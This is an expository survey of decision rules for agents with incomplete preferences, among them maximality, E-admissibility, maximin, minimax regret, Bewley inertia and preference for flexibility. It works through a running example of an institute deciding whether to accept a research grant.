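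Under the three permissive rules (E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance), shrinking the admissible set can remove options but never adds any. For example, if an agent using maximality learns that the probability of heads is at least 0.5, its permitted bets narrow from 1, 2, 3 and 5 to 1 and 3. Under maximin, the same information moves the agent from bet 5 to bet 3, which the rule had previously excluded.

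Interval dominance is appealing partly because it takes less computation than maximality. For n options, it requires 2n calculations, one for each option's highest value and one for its lowest, while comparing every ordered pair for maximality requires n² − n. Troffaes therefore suggests using it as a first screen, since any option it excludes would also fail the maximality test. In *Improving and Benchmarking of Algorithms for Decision Making with Lower Previsions*, Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado (2019) tested this screen with three algorithms for finding maximal options. It helped one but not the other two, which included the fastest.

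### The grant case under plan choice

Maximality permits all four of the institute's plans because no plan is better than another on both functions. Interval dominance also permits all four because every plan reaches 2, the highest of the plans' lowest values, on at least one function. The institute may therefore decline the money, or accept it and use it however it likes, including to finish the survey.

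More generally, under plan choice, maximality never forbids accepting a free gain, because any plan that starts by declining has an equally good counterpart that starts by accepting. It requires accepting only if, for each option on the old menu, a single option on the new menu is better on every utility function. E-admissibility requires accepting under a much weaker condition, since the better new option can differ from one function to another.

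Maximality can even permit an agent to decline an all-round gain. Suppose the agent that faces three equally likely outcomes, and then gains the option of raising any one of them to 40%, has three admissible functions, each of which assigns 3 to a different outcome and 0 to the other two. Declining is worth 1 on every function. Raising an outcome is worth 1.2 on the function that favours it and 0.9 on the other two. Maximality therefore permits declining, because no new plan beats it on all three functions. E-admissibility requires the agent to accept, because declining is not best on any of them.

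In the grant case, randomising changes the verdict. If the institute can toss a fair coin between the trial and basic theory, the toss beats the survey on both functions. Maximality then excludes every plan that ends in the survey, so the institute must accept. A biased coin works too if it picks the trial with a probability q between one third and two thirds, because the toss is worth 1 + 3q on u₁ and 4 − 3q on u₂, and both are then above 2. Interval dominance also requires the institute to accept, because the fair toss is worth 2.5 on both functions and the survey is worth at most 2.

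Randomising does not always have this effect. The agent with three outcomes could choose at random which one to raise. If it gives each the same chance, the three outcomes are again equally likely, which is worth 1 on each function. Any other lottery gives some outcome less than a one-third chance, so it is worse than declining on the function that ranks that outcome highest. Walley's proof that the two rules agree on menus with all mixtures does not apply here, because this agent's set leaves out the averages of its functions. If the set contained them, it would include a function that values all three outcomes equally, and E-admissibility would permit declining too.

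### Small costs and bonuses

Without the coin, small changes in the terms of the grant do not affect the institute's choice. The trial is 2 ahead of the survey on u₁ and 1 behind it on u₂. The two therefore remain unranked unless a bonus for choosing the trial exceeds 1, which makes it better on both functions, or a penalty exceeds 2, which makes it worse on both.

Suppose accepting the grant lowers utility by e, whichever project follows. Accepting and then finishing the survey is excluded for any e above 0, because declining gives the same result without the loss. The trial and basic theory remain permitted until e passes 2, and declining is always permitted. Maximality's verdict on the grant therefore doesn't change at e = 0.5, the point at which E-admissibility stops requiring the institute to accept if its set includes the averages. If the institute can toss a coin, maximality's verdict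 also changes at 0.5.

The result changes if the institute receives a bonus for accepting, whichever project it then pursues. It could take the bonus and finish the survey, which is better on both functions than finishing the survey without the bonus. Maximality therefore requires the institute to accept, however small the bonus is. So an agent that is permitted to decline a free gain may have to accept it if the offer includes even one extra dollar that the agent values on every function.

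This works only because the survey stays on the menu. If the grant's terms ruled out the survey, accepting would be a costly gain, and the institute would be free to decline with a bonus of up to 1. Interval dominance can require a larger bonus even when the old option stays. If the survey were worth 2 on one function and 3 on the other, the bonus would have to exceed 1, because the survey's lowest value with the bonus must exceed its highest value without it.

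### Two conditions that pull apart

De Bock (2020), in *Archimedean Choice Functions*, identifies the conditions that separate maximality from E-admissibility. Much as Walley does, he treats one option as better than another if the agent would pay some positive price to swap the second for the first. He starts with basic conditions that both rules satisfy, including that adding the same gamble to every option leaves the choice unchanged. He then singles out each rule by adding one further condition.

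For maximality, the condition is that choice is binary, meaning that an option is permitted in a menu exactly when it would be permitted against each rival alone. For E-admissibility, the condition is called mixing. It implies that if the agent would exclude an option when mixtures of its rivals are available, it must also exclude that option when those mixtures are unavailable.

The grant case shows why an agent cannot generally satisfy both conditions. The institute may choose the survey when either project is the only alternative, so a binary rule must also permit the survey when both projects are available. But the institute would reject the survey if it could toss a coin between the projects, so a mixing rule must exclude the survey even when it can't. De Bock proves that the two conditions hold together only if the agent has a single probability function, in which case it maximises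 expected utility.

Bradley finds it odd to require mixing, because the choice among available options then depends on unavailable ones. Levi makes his complaint about discarded information more precise by pointing out that, on a finite menu, an option is maximal exactly when it comes first in some complete ranking consistent with the agent's pairwise preferences. In the grant case, every ranking of the survey, the trial and basic theory is consistent with those preferences, including rankings that put the survey first. But the survey does not come first under u₁, u₂ or any average of them.

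Bradley's objection is hard to answer if mixing is supposed to be self-evident. It is weaker against Levi's argument against the survey, which does not depend on coins.

### Do these rules permit too much?

Maximality can permit an option whose advantages are tiny. Bradley's example adds a small sure payment to the bet on ten heads. With a payment of £0.01, the bet on ten heads is better than the bet on one head only if the coin's probability of heads is below 0.01 or above about 0.999. At a probability of 0.8, the bet on one head is worth £0.80 and the bet on ten heads, including the payment, is worth about £0.12. Both versions of maximality still permit the bet on ten heads, and so does E-admissibility.

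Gains can have the same structure. Suppose the foundation funds only the trial, but so generously that the trial is worth 100 on u₁ and 1.99 on u₂. The survey is still worth 2 on both. Maximality permits the institute to decline, which gives up 98 on u₁ to avoid losing 0.01 on u₂.

A defender can answer that a rule may allow an option without endorsing it. Bradley distinguishes between reading a choice rule as endorsing every option it allows and reading it as only advising against the options it excludes. A vegetarian diner, for example, rules out the dishes with meat without thinking the remaining dishes equally good. Bradley accepts maximality on the second reading, as a necessary but not sufficient condition for a rational choice. He has not found a stricter rule without serious faults of its own, and he counts E-admissibility's violation of property γ as one such fault.

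On this reading, much of the decision depends on the secondary criterion the agent applies next. Walley allows several, including maximin, and does not recommend maximin over the others. Levi observes that maximin options are already maximal, so applying maximin after maximality gives the same result as applying maximin alone. An institute that broke ties by maximin would finish the survey, with or without the grant. If it instead chose the plan with the highest possible value, it would have to accept the grant and take on one of the new projects. In such cases the secondary criterion alone determines whether the agent must gain resources.

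Sen replies that a rule should permit more than one option when a conflict is unresolved, and that demanding one answer would misdescribe the agent's reasons. This is persuasive for Ashraf, who has weighty reasons on each side, but less so for the bet on ten heads, which is better only by a penny and only at extreme biases. The problem there may be the admissible set, however. An agent confident that the probability of heads lies between 0.05 and 0.95 should leave more extreme values out of the set, and maximality then excludes the bet.

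The overfunded trial is harder to deal with this way, because u₂ may represent a value the institute really holds. Jansen and colleagues propose an intermediate rule that lets an agent set how far a maximal option may depart from being E-admissible. That could rule out compromises like the survey in the original grant case, but it cannot help with the overfunded trial. There the institute has only two outcomes to choose between, and declining is already E-admissible because u₂ ranks the survey first by 0.01.

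## Maximin and related rules: guard against the worst evaluation

Maximality and interval dominance allow the institute almost any use of the grant, but maximin, which ranks options by their lowest value, usually allows only one. The lowest value is 2 for finishing the survey and 1 for each of the projects, so the institute finishes the survey.

In symbols, the score of x is

m(x) = the minimum of u(x) over all u in U,

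and the rule allows the options in the menu with the greatest m(x). If the set consists of probabilities, m(x) is the lowest expected utility of x, and the rule goes by the name Γ-maximin. An agent that knows nothing at all about the state of the world has every probability in its set. As Troffaes points out, m(x) is then just the worst payoff x can bring.

Maximin gives the institute the same result whether or not the set includes the averages of u₁ and u₂, because an average never falls below the lower of the two values. Under E-admissibility, adding the averages does change the result.

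### Why go by the lowest value?

*Unreliable probabilities, risk taking, and decision making* (Gärdenfors and Sahlin 2012, a reprint of their 1982 paper) defends the rule with an example of three tennis matches. Miss Julie knows the players in the first match well and expects it to be even. She knows nothing about the players in the second. In the third, she has heard that one player is far better than the other, but not which one. If pressed for a probability, she would say one half each time, and an agent with a single probability function would then have to treat bets on the three matches alike. Gärdenfors and Sahlin think she may reasonably bet on the first match and refuse the same bet on the others, because her information about the first is much better.

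In their procedure, the agent first drops the probability functions that are not reliable enough given what it knows. How reliable a function must be depends on how much risk the agent will accept of dropping the correct one. The agent then chooses the option with the highest minimum expected utility across the remaining functions.

*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) starts from a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 black balls and 50 red ones. A second holds 100 balls, black and red in unknown proportions. Many people do not mind which colour they bet on, but would rather bet on the first urn than the second. No single probability function fits this pattern, because black and red from the second urn would each need a probability below one half, yet the two must add up to 1. An agent might instead consider every probability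 from 0.4 to 0.6 for drawing black from the second urn, and judge each bet by its lowest probability of winning. It would then treat either bet on the second urn as a 40% chance of winning, so it would prefer the first urn.

Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that an agent maximises its minimum expected utility exactly when its preferences satisfy certain axioms. Two of these take the place of the usual independence axiom:

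- Certainty-independence: mixing two acts with the same constant prospect, one that does not depend on the state of the world, never changes which act the agent prefers.
- Uncertainty aversion: if two acts are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either.

Full independence would rule out a preference for hedging. Gilboa and colleagues describe one act that pays 1 in the first of two states and 0 in the second, and another that does the reverse. An agent with no information about which state holds may treat the acts as equal. But an even mixture of the two is worth one half in both states, while mixing the first act with itself leaves the uncertainty unchanged. The agent can sensibly prefer the first mixture, but independence would require it to be indifferent between them.

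However, Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms include completeness, so they do not explain why an agent with incomplete preferences should adopt maximin. Gilboa and colleagues address this by giving the agent two rankings. The first contains only preferences that the agent could convince others are right. It follows unanimity, so it leaves some pairs of options unranked. The second is complete and guides choice, and its preferences need only be ones that others could not convince the agent are wrong. It keeps every preference in the first ranking and is also cautious. It places a constant prospect at least as high as an uncertain act unless the first ranking places the act at least as high as the constant prospect.

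Together with the other axioms, these two conditions lead to maximin. Suppose an act's lowest expected utility is 1. Its expected utility exceeds 0.9 under every probability, so the complete ranking must place it above a constant prospect worth 0.9. Its expected utility is below 1.1 under at least one probability, so caution requires the agent to rank a constant prospect worth 1.1 at least as high as the act. The same reasoning applies to values arbitrarily close to 1 on either side, so the agent must value the act at exactly 1.

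This also offers a reply to Walley's point that a rule should not add preferences the agent does not have. On the two-ranking view, an institute can choose the survey without claiming that others should think it better than the trial. But the caution condition assumes much of what a critic of maximin would dispute, and Gilboa and colleagues themselves call it "a much more demanding assumption" than keeping the preferences of the first ranking.

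### Caution about values

The argument for caution suits the version of the grant case with uncertain weather. It is less convincing for the institute's own case, where all three outcomes are certain but their worth is unsettled. Gilboa and colleagues assume that the agent can rank all constant prospects, so their result does not cover an agent with gaps in its values.

Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2015), in *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect*, develop a counterpart for values when the outcomes are sums of money. Under each utility function, a lottery has a certainty equivalent, the sure sum with the same expected utility as the lottery. The agent values the lottery at the lowest of these sums. For example, someone who finds any certainty equivalent from $3,500 to $4,500 plausible for an even chance of $0 or $10,000 will pay at most $3,500 for that chance.

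They show that this rule, too, comes from completing an incomplete ranking cautiously, by choosing the sure sum whenever the agent cannot rank it against a lottery. The rule also reproduces a well-known experimental pattern: many people prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. Expected utility theory rules this out, because the second pair offers a one-in-four chance of each option in the first. Two utility functions are enough to explain it. In one example, the lowest certainty equivalent of the 80% chance is about $2,904, which is less than the sure $3,000, while the lowest for the 20% chance is $535, compared with $530 for the 25% chance.

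The cautious agent in this model is cautious only about lotteries and always prefers more money to less, because every utility function in its set increases with money. Fabio Maccheroni's earlier model takes the plain minimum of the expected utilities instead, so even a sure outcome can have several values. The institute's outcomes are not sums of money, so it has to use the plain minimum, which assumes that u₁ and u₂ share a scale.

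### When maximin requires a gain

Let V(M) be the highest score on the menu M. Suppose a free gain enlarges M to M′, and the agent judges by plan choice.

The option that scored V(M) is still available after accepting, so V(M′) is at least V(M). The best plan that begins with accepting therefore scores at least as high as any plan that begins with declining, and maximin permits the gain. If V(M′) equals V(M), the best plans of each kind tie, and the agent may accept or decline. If V(M′) is greater than V(M), maximin requires the gain. This happens exactly when some new option has a higher lowest value than every old option.

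The grant fails this condition. The highest score is 2 before and after accepting, so maximin permits the institute to accept or decline the money, and the institute finishes the survey either way. If accepting lowers utility by e on both functions, the best score after accepting is 2 − e, so maximin forbids accepting whenever e is positive.

An all-round gain can be worth just as little. The agent that gains the ability to make any one of three equally likely outcomes more likely would lower its score from 1 to 0.9 by using it. It would therefore give up nothing to get that ability.

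Randomising can make a gain valuable. The fair toss between the trial and basic theory scores 2.5, so an institute that can commit to it must accept the grant at any cost below 0.5. The threshold is the same under E-admissibility with the averages included. The best score any random plan can guarantee equals the lowest value that the better project reaches as the weights on u₁ and u₂ vary. The result depends on plan choice, because after the toss the survey scores higher than the selected project.

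### Cautious agents that want resources

Suppose the institute is already running the trial, worth (4, 1). A foundation offers to fund a small theory group if the institute scales the trial down. The result would be worth (3.5, 2.5). This is a costly gain, because the original trial would no longer be available. Maximin requires the institute to accept, since the lowest value would rise from 1 to 2.5. It would still require this if the result were worth less on both functions, as long as the reduction was under 1.5. E-admissibility and maximality permit the institute to refuse, since u₁ ranks the original trial higher.

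Under maximin, a resource's value depends on which utility functions it helps. If the survey is worth (2, 2), equipment that raises its value to 3 on u₁ alone leaves the score at 2, and so does equipment that raises it to 3 on u₂ alone. The institute would pay nothing for either item by itself, but up to 1 for both, since together they make the survey worth (3, 3). A resource that adds the same amount to every option on every function always raises the score by that amount. An agent using maximin therefore has a reason to acquire money or other all-purpose resources even when it has none to acquire specialised ones. It may even have to hold a modest reserve that E-admissibility forbids, as the example from Schervish and colleagues showed.

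An agent that applies its caution to final outcomes can therefore be cautious without being averse to resources. Applying caution to changes gives different results. *Caution and Reference Effects* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2024) models people who are unsure how to trade one good against another and evaluate trades cautiously. They show an endowment effect, which means they ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it. For instance, someone who thinks a mug is worth between $3 and $7 might pay at most $3 for it but want at least $7 to part with it. An institute that judged the theory group this way would see a change of −0.5 on u₁ and +1.5 on u₂, and would refuse because of the possible loss.

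### Regret, optimism and leximin

Savage suggested minimising the greatest regret instead. An option's regret on a function is the best value available on that function minus the option's value. In the grant case the best value is 4 on both functions, so the survey has a regret of 2 on each. The trial has a regret of 0 on u₁ and 3 on u₂, and basic theory has the reverse. Minimax regret therefore picks the survey, and the institute may accept or decline the grant. If accepting lowers the value of each later option by e, the regret of declining falls to 2 − e, while finishing the survey after accepting still has a regret of 2. The rule then forbids accepting, as maximin does.

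If the grant could fund only the trial, the best available values would be 4 and 2. The greatest regret would be 2 for the survey and 1 for the trial, so the institute would have to accept the grant and run the trial. It must still accept if the grant has a cost of 0.4, since the greatest regret is then 1.6 for declining and 1.4 for the trial. If the foundation also lets the money go to basic theory, at the same cost, the trial's greatest regret rises to 3 and the institute must decline. The institute therefore accepts a specialised resource but declines a more flexible one at the same cost, because each project the grant could fund is now compared with the other. Under E-admissibility, by contrast, the institute may decline either specialised grant but must accept the flexible one.

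Maximin avoids this reversal because it scores each option independently of the rest of the menu. Adding an option that the agent does not take therefore never changes the agent's choice among the others. Gärdenfors and Sahlin found that Levi's rule lacks this consistency.

Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise between pessimism and optimism. His rule gives weight h to an option's lowest value and 1 − h to its highest. The survey scores 2 whatever h is, and each of the two projects scores

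h × 1 + (1 − h) × 4 = 4 − 3h.

This is above 2 when h is below 2/3, and the institute must then accept the grant and pursue one of the projects. With h = 1/2, it must accept the grant at any cost below 0.5. At h = 2/3 the three outcomes tie, and when h is above 2/3 the institute finishes the survey, so a free grant is optional and a costly one is forbidden. Among the six bets on a coin, the rule picks bet 2 when h is below 1/7, bet 3 when h is between 1/7 and 5/6, and bet 5 when h is above 5/6. The rule does not specify what h should be.

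Leximin compares the lowest values of the options, as maximin does, but if those tie it compares the second-lowest, and so on. Both rules choose the survey in the grant case. They differ on whether the institute must accept the equipment that would make the survey worth (3, 2). Leximin requires it to accept, because the equipment raises the second-lowest value from 2 to 3 and leaves the lowest at 2. Leximin is hard to apply to a set that includes all the averages of u₁ and u₂, because there may be no second-lowest value among infinitely many.

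The table compares the four rules under plan choice, without randomising. "Permitted" here means that declining is permitted too.

| Offer | Maximin | Leximin | Minimax regret | Hurwicz, h = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant for either project, free | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Required |
| The same grant at a cost of 0.1 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Required |
| Grant for the trial only, free | Permitted | Permitted | Required | Required |
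| Equipment for a survey worth (3, 2), free | Permitted | Required | Required | Required |
| Overfunded trial worth (100, 1.99), free | Permitted | Permitted | Required | Required |
| Theory group: (3.5, 2.5) replaces (4, 1) | Required | Required | Required | Required |

None of the rules forbids accepting a free gain. Accepting the gain and then choosing an option that was already available gives the same outcome as declining the gain and choosing that option, so any rule that evaluates plans only by their outcomes must treat the two plans alike.

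### When one function settles the matter

Maximin lets the institute accept the money for the overfunded trial but forbids it to run the trial, because running it would lose 0.01 on u₂. Adding a hundred more functions that rank the trial far ahead would not change this, because the lowest value would still come from u₂.

Defenders of maximin reply that the problem is what the agent includes in its set. Gärdenfors and Sahlin screen out unreliable probability functions before looking for the minimum. Gilboa and colleagues accept that many people find worst-case evaluation unreasonable, and let the complete ranking use a smaller set than the unanimous ranking does. They compare deciding what counts as hard evidence to choosing a significance level in statistics. These replies work better for beliefs than for values. A probability function can fit the evidence poorly, but it is less clear what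 would make u₂ unreliable if the institute really cares about understanding.

The screening has to be careful even for beliefs. Suppose Miss Julie considers the third tennis match and keeps only two probability functions, each giving one player a probability of 1 of winning and the other 0. Offered odds of a billion to one on whichever player she likes, she refuses, because each bet is a sure loss under one of the two functions. She would do well to let a coin pick the player, since that gives her an even chance of winning under both functions. If she allows the weaker player even a 1% chance, a stake of 1 has a lowest expected value of about 10 million, and she takes the bet without a coin.

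A related criticism is that maximin is not cautious in the ordinary sense. Suppose an agent could be in either of two situations and has no probabilities for them. A safe option is worth 2 in the first and 10 in the second. A risky option has a 99% chance of losing 1,000 and a 1% chance of winning 99,500 in either situation, for an expected value of 5. Under maximin, the agent chooses the risky option, because 5 is more than the safe option's worst value of 2, and will almost certainly lose 1,000. The rule guards only against uncertainty about which function in the set to use, so the agent accepts ordinary gambles as readily as it would under expected utility theory.

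If these numbers are utilities, they already reflect how bad the loss would be, and the gamble is less reckless than it looks. But the critic can then ask why the agent needs a special rule, since a utility function that counts large losses heavily would make the agent cautious about every kind of uncertainty. Troffaes notes that maximin is the best policy against an opponent who picks the probabilities to hurt the agent, but the critic sees no reason to assume such an opponent. A defender can answer that the agent has weights to use only when the chances are known, which is the distinction people seem to draw between Ellsberg's urns. The dispute is then about whether an agent should ever lack a definite probability, so it does not affect the institute, whose two utility functions are not rival guesses about a fact.

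### Ties between an option and a better one

Maximin permits the institute to turn down the free equipment that would make the survey worth (3, 2), even though the improved survey is better on u₁ and no worse on u₂. Similarly, if an agent's set of probabilities for a lottery ticket winning includes 0, the ticket and an empty envelope both score 0, and the agent may take the envelope. Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms allow this. They require an act that is at least as good in every state to rank at least as high, but they don't require it to rank strictly higher when it is also better in some states.

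Troffaes avoids the problem by first removing the options that Walley's extra condition excludes, including the empty envelope. Similarly, with utility functions, we can apply the never-worse version of maximality first, and the institute would then have to accept the equipment. Leximin gives the same result without a separate step.

Both remedies only break ties. If using the equipment lowered the survey's value on u₂ from 2 to 1.99, the improved survey would no longer be at least as good as the original on every function, and its lowest value would be below 2. Maximin, with or without the extra step, and leximin would then forbid the institute to use the equipment, however much it added on u₁.

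## Rules that keep the status quo, keep options open or avoid later indecision

Maximin and its relatives judge the institute's plans only by their values on u₁ and u₂. A cautious institute might also care about what it is already doing, or about whether its aims will be any clearer when it has to spend the money. Economists have modelled three such policies, any of which could be called "conservative". One agent keeps what it has until it finds something clearly better, another keeps its options open, and a third avoids menus that it would struggle to choose from. Offered the same free grant, the second agent accepts and the third declines. The first also declines, but would keep the money if it already had it.

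### Leaving the status quo only for a clear improvement

The economist Truman Bewley proposed the first policy in a paper circulated in 1986 and published in 2002. His agent has a default option and ranks acts by unanimity across a set of probabilities. *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (2020) states Bewley's condition, known as inertia: the agent chooses an alternative over the default if and only if its incomplete preference ranks the alternative higher. *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning* (2020) gives the example of a doctor who follows Bewley's rule and switches from an established treatment to a new one only if there is good reason to, keeping the old one if the evidence is mixed.

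The condition works the same way for a set of utility functions. With status quo s, the agent moves to x only if

u(x) > u(s) for every u in U.

If several alternatives pass this test, the agent can take one that no other option beats. It then always ends up with an option that maximality allows. Inertia therefore narrows what maximality permits, using the agent's starting point. Levi's security step similarly narrows what E-admissibility permits, but uses the worst evaluation.

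Suppose the institute is working on the survey and does not have the grant, so its status quo is worth (2, 2). The trial is worse on u₂, basic theory is worse on u₁, and accepting the money only to finish the survey leads back to (2, 2). No plan is better on both functions, so under inertia the institute must decline the grant, even though it is a free gain. None of the earlier rules forbids a free gain under plan choice, because they compare plans only by their outcomes. Inertia treats "decline" differently from "accept, then finish the survey" because only declining keeps the status quo.

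Now suppose the foundation paid the grant last year and the institute is already running the trial, so its status quo is worth (4, 1). Returning the money and going back to the survey would be worse on u₁, so the institute keeps the grant. The two utility functions and the outcomes are the same as before, so the verdict differs only because the starting point does.

The starting point can outweigh a substantial loss. If keeping the grant lowers every outcome by e, the trial is worth (4 − e, 1 − e), and returning the money is better on both functions only when e is above 2. An institute running the trial will therefore accept any loss up to 2 to keep a grant that an institute without it would not take even if e were 0.

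A small bonus can also lead the agent to leave the status quo. If accepting adds 0.1 to every outcome on both functions, finishing the survey with the grant is worth (2.1, 2.1), which beats the status quo, so the institute accepts. But this plan then becomes the new status quo, and neither the trial at (4.1, 1.1) nor basic theory at (1.1, 4.1) is better on both functions, so the institute never uses the money for either project.

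*Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning* studies a stricter test, in which the alternative's worst evaluation must be higher than the status quo's best one. This test gives the same results as Bewley's when the status quo is the survey, which is worth 2 on both functions, but it is much harder to pass when the status quo is the trial. An improved trial worth (4.5, 1.5) would be better on both functions, but the institute would turn it down because its lowest value, 1.5, is far below the current trial's highest value, 4.

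Inertia is attractive because every move is an improvement on every function, so no series of moves can leave the agent worse off on any function than where it began. But it is hard to say what the status quo is. If the foundation transfers the money automatically and the institute has to fill in a form to send it back, keeping the grant looks like the default, so changing the paperwork reverses the verdict. *Confidence as a Source of Deferral* (2018) calls this kind of choice "deferral to nature": the agent is not sure which option is best, so it leaves things as they are. That may be a sensible way to end a deliberation, but it gives no reason to think that the starting point is any good.

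### Keeping options open when in doubt

An agent that is not sure what to choose can leave the decision to its later self. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied agents who first choose a set of options and later choose one option from it. Such an agent has a preference for flexibility if it finds every set at least as good as each of its subsets. It may also strictly prefer the union of two sets to either one. An agent that knows its one utility function never strictly prefers the union to both sets, because it values a set by its best option, and the best option in the union is already in one of the two sets.

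Koida (2018), in *Indecisiveness, preference for flexibility, and a unique subjective state space*, uses the example of someone packing sunscreen or an umbrella before knowing the weather. She would rather take both, because she expects to know which one she needs by the time she needs it. The weather here stands for her own future tastes, which no one else may be able to observe. In the simplest version of the model, the agent gives each utility function u a positive weight w(u), with the weights adding up to 1, and values a menu M at

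F(M) = the sum over u of w(u) × (the highest u(x) among the options x in M).

Without the grant, the menu is {k}, with a value of 2. With the grant, it is {k, a, b}. Option a is best on u₁ and b is best on u₂, each with a utility of 4, so the menu has a value of 4 whatever the weights. The institute must accept the grant, and would still accept if doing so reduced that value by less than 2.

Pejsachowicz and Toussaert (2017), in *Choice deferral, indecisiveness and preference for flexibility*, derive a preference for flexibility from a rule of thumb: "Whenever in doubt, don't commit; just leave options open." They give the agent two rankings of menus. One is incomplete and represents what the agent is sure of, while the other is complete and represents what it chooses. As Koida states it, the axiom of cautious deferral connects the two:

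if the first ranking leaves menus A and B unranked, the second ranks A ∪ B at least as high as A.

Pejsachowicz and Toussaert combine this axiom with the usual independence and continuity conditions, applied to menus instead of single lotteries. They find that an agent with even the slightest indecisiveness must then prefer flexibility across all menus, including those it had no trouble ranking.

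This is a strong conclusion, because people often have good reasons to want fewer options. A dieter may prefer a restaurant with no desserts because she would find them hard to resist. That preference violates Kreps's condition, since she ranks a menu below one of its subsets. Pejsachowicz and Toussaert's result implies that, if she is ever in doubt, she cannot keep this preference while always following the deferral rule and satisfying the other conditions. They describe this as a fundamental tension between self-control and the tendency to defer choices.

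If the institute compares menus by their best value on each function, it can compare the larger menu with the smaller one in two steps. It cannot rank {k}, worth (2, 2), against {a}, worth (4, 1), so cautious deferral makes {k, a} at least as good as {k}. It also cannot rank {k, a}, whose best values are (4, 2), against {b}, worth (1, 4), so {k, a, b} is at least as good as {k, a}. Accepting the grant is therefore at least as good as declining it.

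"At least as good" allows a tie, in which case the institute could still decline. Koida uses a stronger axiom, dominance consistency, under which adding an option makes a menu strictly better exactly when no existing option, and no random mixture of existing options, is at least as good as the new one on every function. Here k is worse than a on u₁, and every mixture of k and a is worse than b on u₂, so each addition is a strict improvement and the institute must accept.

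This agent cares little about old options for their own sake. If the institute already had a and b, adding the survey would be worth nothing, because a fair coin toss between the two projects is worth 2.5 on both functions. The institute would therefore have to accept the grant even if the foundation made it abandon the survey.

Koida proves that, given some basic conditions and independence for options, this axiom makes the set of functions behind the agent's unranked pairs identical to the set behind its taste for flexibility. If only half of the axiom holds, the two sets can differ. For example, an agent might overlook some of its future tastes when it evaluates menus and notice them only when it compares options. An institute that overlooked u₂ in this way would see value in adding the trial but not in adding basic theory.

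These results concern only the choice between menus. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) points out that cautious deferral essentially requires preferences over menus rather than simple options. If an institute accepted the grant because it was in doubt, and is still in doubt when the money arrives, the rule does not determine how to spend it.

### Avoiding menus that are hard to choose from

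The agent in the third model worries about this situation. *Indecisiveness aversion and preference for commitment* (Danan, Guerdjikova and Zimper 2009, published in 2012) assumes that the agent will still be uncertain of its preferences when it chooses from the menu. The agent dislikes choosing between options that it cannot rank with certainty, and it fears that the one it picks will turn out to be the worst. But it ignores any option that is worse than another on every function, since it would never pick that option.

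Let D(M) be the options in M that remain. Koida describes the resulting formula as one that aggregates the lowest utilities instead of the highest. With a weighted average, the value of a menu is

G(M) = the sum over u of w(u) × (the lowest u(x) among the options x in D(M)).

In the grant case, all three options remain after acceptance. The worst on u₁ is basic theory, worth 1, and the worst on u₂ is the trial, also worth 1. The menu {k, a, b} therefore has a value of 1 whatever the weights, while {k} has a value of 2, so the institute declines. It would even take a loss of up to 1 on both functions to avoid the grant. It would accept only if the bonus for accepting exceeded 1, whereas under maximality or inertia any bonus is enough when the survey stays available.

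Being able to toss a coin does not help this agent. The fair toss between the projects beats the survey and so removes it from D(M), but the trial and basic theory remain, and their worst values are still 1. The same toss makes the grant worth taking under maximin, because a maximin agent can count on itself to choose the toss, whereas this agent fears that it will choose something else.

The table compares the two ways of valuing menus when u₁ and u₂ have equal weight.

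| Menu | Value if the agent keeps options open | Value if the agent fears later indecision |
|---|---|---|
| Survey only: {k} | 2 | 2 |
| Trial only: {a} | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Survey or trial: {k, a} | 3 | 1.5 |
| Trial or basic theory: {a, b} | 4 | 1 |
| All three: {k, a, b} | 4 | 1 |

The agent in the right-hand column avoids menus with several undominated options, which free gains often produce, but it does not object to money itself. It would accept a grant that obliged it to drop the survey and run the trial, since 2.5 is more than 2, but refuse the same grant if it could still finish the survey. It would also accept equipment that raised the survey's value to 3 on both functions, because it would then rule out the original survey and have nothing left to be undecided about.

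The figure of 2.5 for the trial raises a problem for the model. The institute leaves a and k unranked as options, yet it ranks the menu {a} above the menu {k}. Koida shows that this can happen whenever an agent ranks options by unanimity and menus by an aggregate. A critic can ask why the institute should fear the later choice. If it is willing to weight u₁ and u₂ equally when it picks a menu, it could use the same weights when it spends the money, and would be sure of getting 2.5. The defender has to reply that the later decision-makers may not use those weights. The case for declining then depends on a prediction about how the institute will behave when it is undecided.

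### Whether the conflict ends before the choice

Kreps's agent and the one that fears later indecision can have the same set of utility functions and be equally unsure which one is right. They differ mainly in when they expect to find out. In models of flexibility, the agent finds out before it chooses from the menu, so it can match its choice to its tastes. Danan, Guerdjikova and Zimper assume that the uncertainty "will only resolve after the ex post stage", that is, after the final choice.

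One can combine the two assumptions by supposing that the institute has a probability q of settling on u₁ or u₂ before it spends the money. If it does, it will get 4 by the function it settles on. If it doesn't, it fears getting 1. Accepting is then worth

4q + 1 × (1 − q) = 1 + 3q,

which is more than 2 when q is above one third. An institute with a fair chance of making up its mind in time should therefore take the grant even if it dreads being undecided.

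The refusal depends not only on the expected timing but also on the assumption that an undecided agent may end up with any undominated option, including the worst. If the institute could instead rely on itself to finish the survey whenever it was still undecided, accepting would be worth 4q + 2 × (1 − q). This is never below 2, so the institute would have no reason to decline even if q were zero.

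Pessimism about future tastes doesn't by itself make an agent prefer small menus either. Gorno and Natenzon show in *Subjective ambiguity and preference for flexibility* that every utility representation of a preference for larger menus equals the minmax value of an agent that is extremely pessimistic about its future tastes. For example, an institute might assume that it will end up with whichever function makes the menu worth least, but that it will know which one when it chooses. It would still accept the grant, because it could reach 4 on either function with the grant and only 2 without it. The agent that declines the grant is also pessimistic about what it will choose from the menu.

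Neither timing quite fits an agent whose preferences are permanently incomplete, since it has no true utility function to discover. Arlegi, Bourgeois-Gironde and Hualde (2020) discuss this case in *On the aversion to incomplete preferences*, using Sen's distinction between tentative and assertive incompleteness. Incompleteness is tentative if more thought or information may lead the agent to rank the options, and assertive if the options cannot be ranked at all. When it is assertive, deferring the choice has no value, because the agent will be no better placed to choose later. The agent also cannot fear finding out that it chose wrongly, because there is no ranking that could show this.

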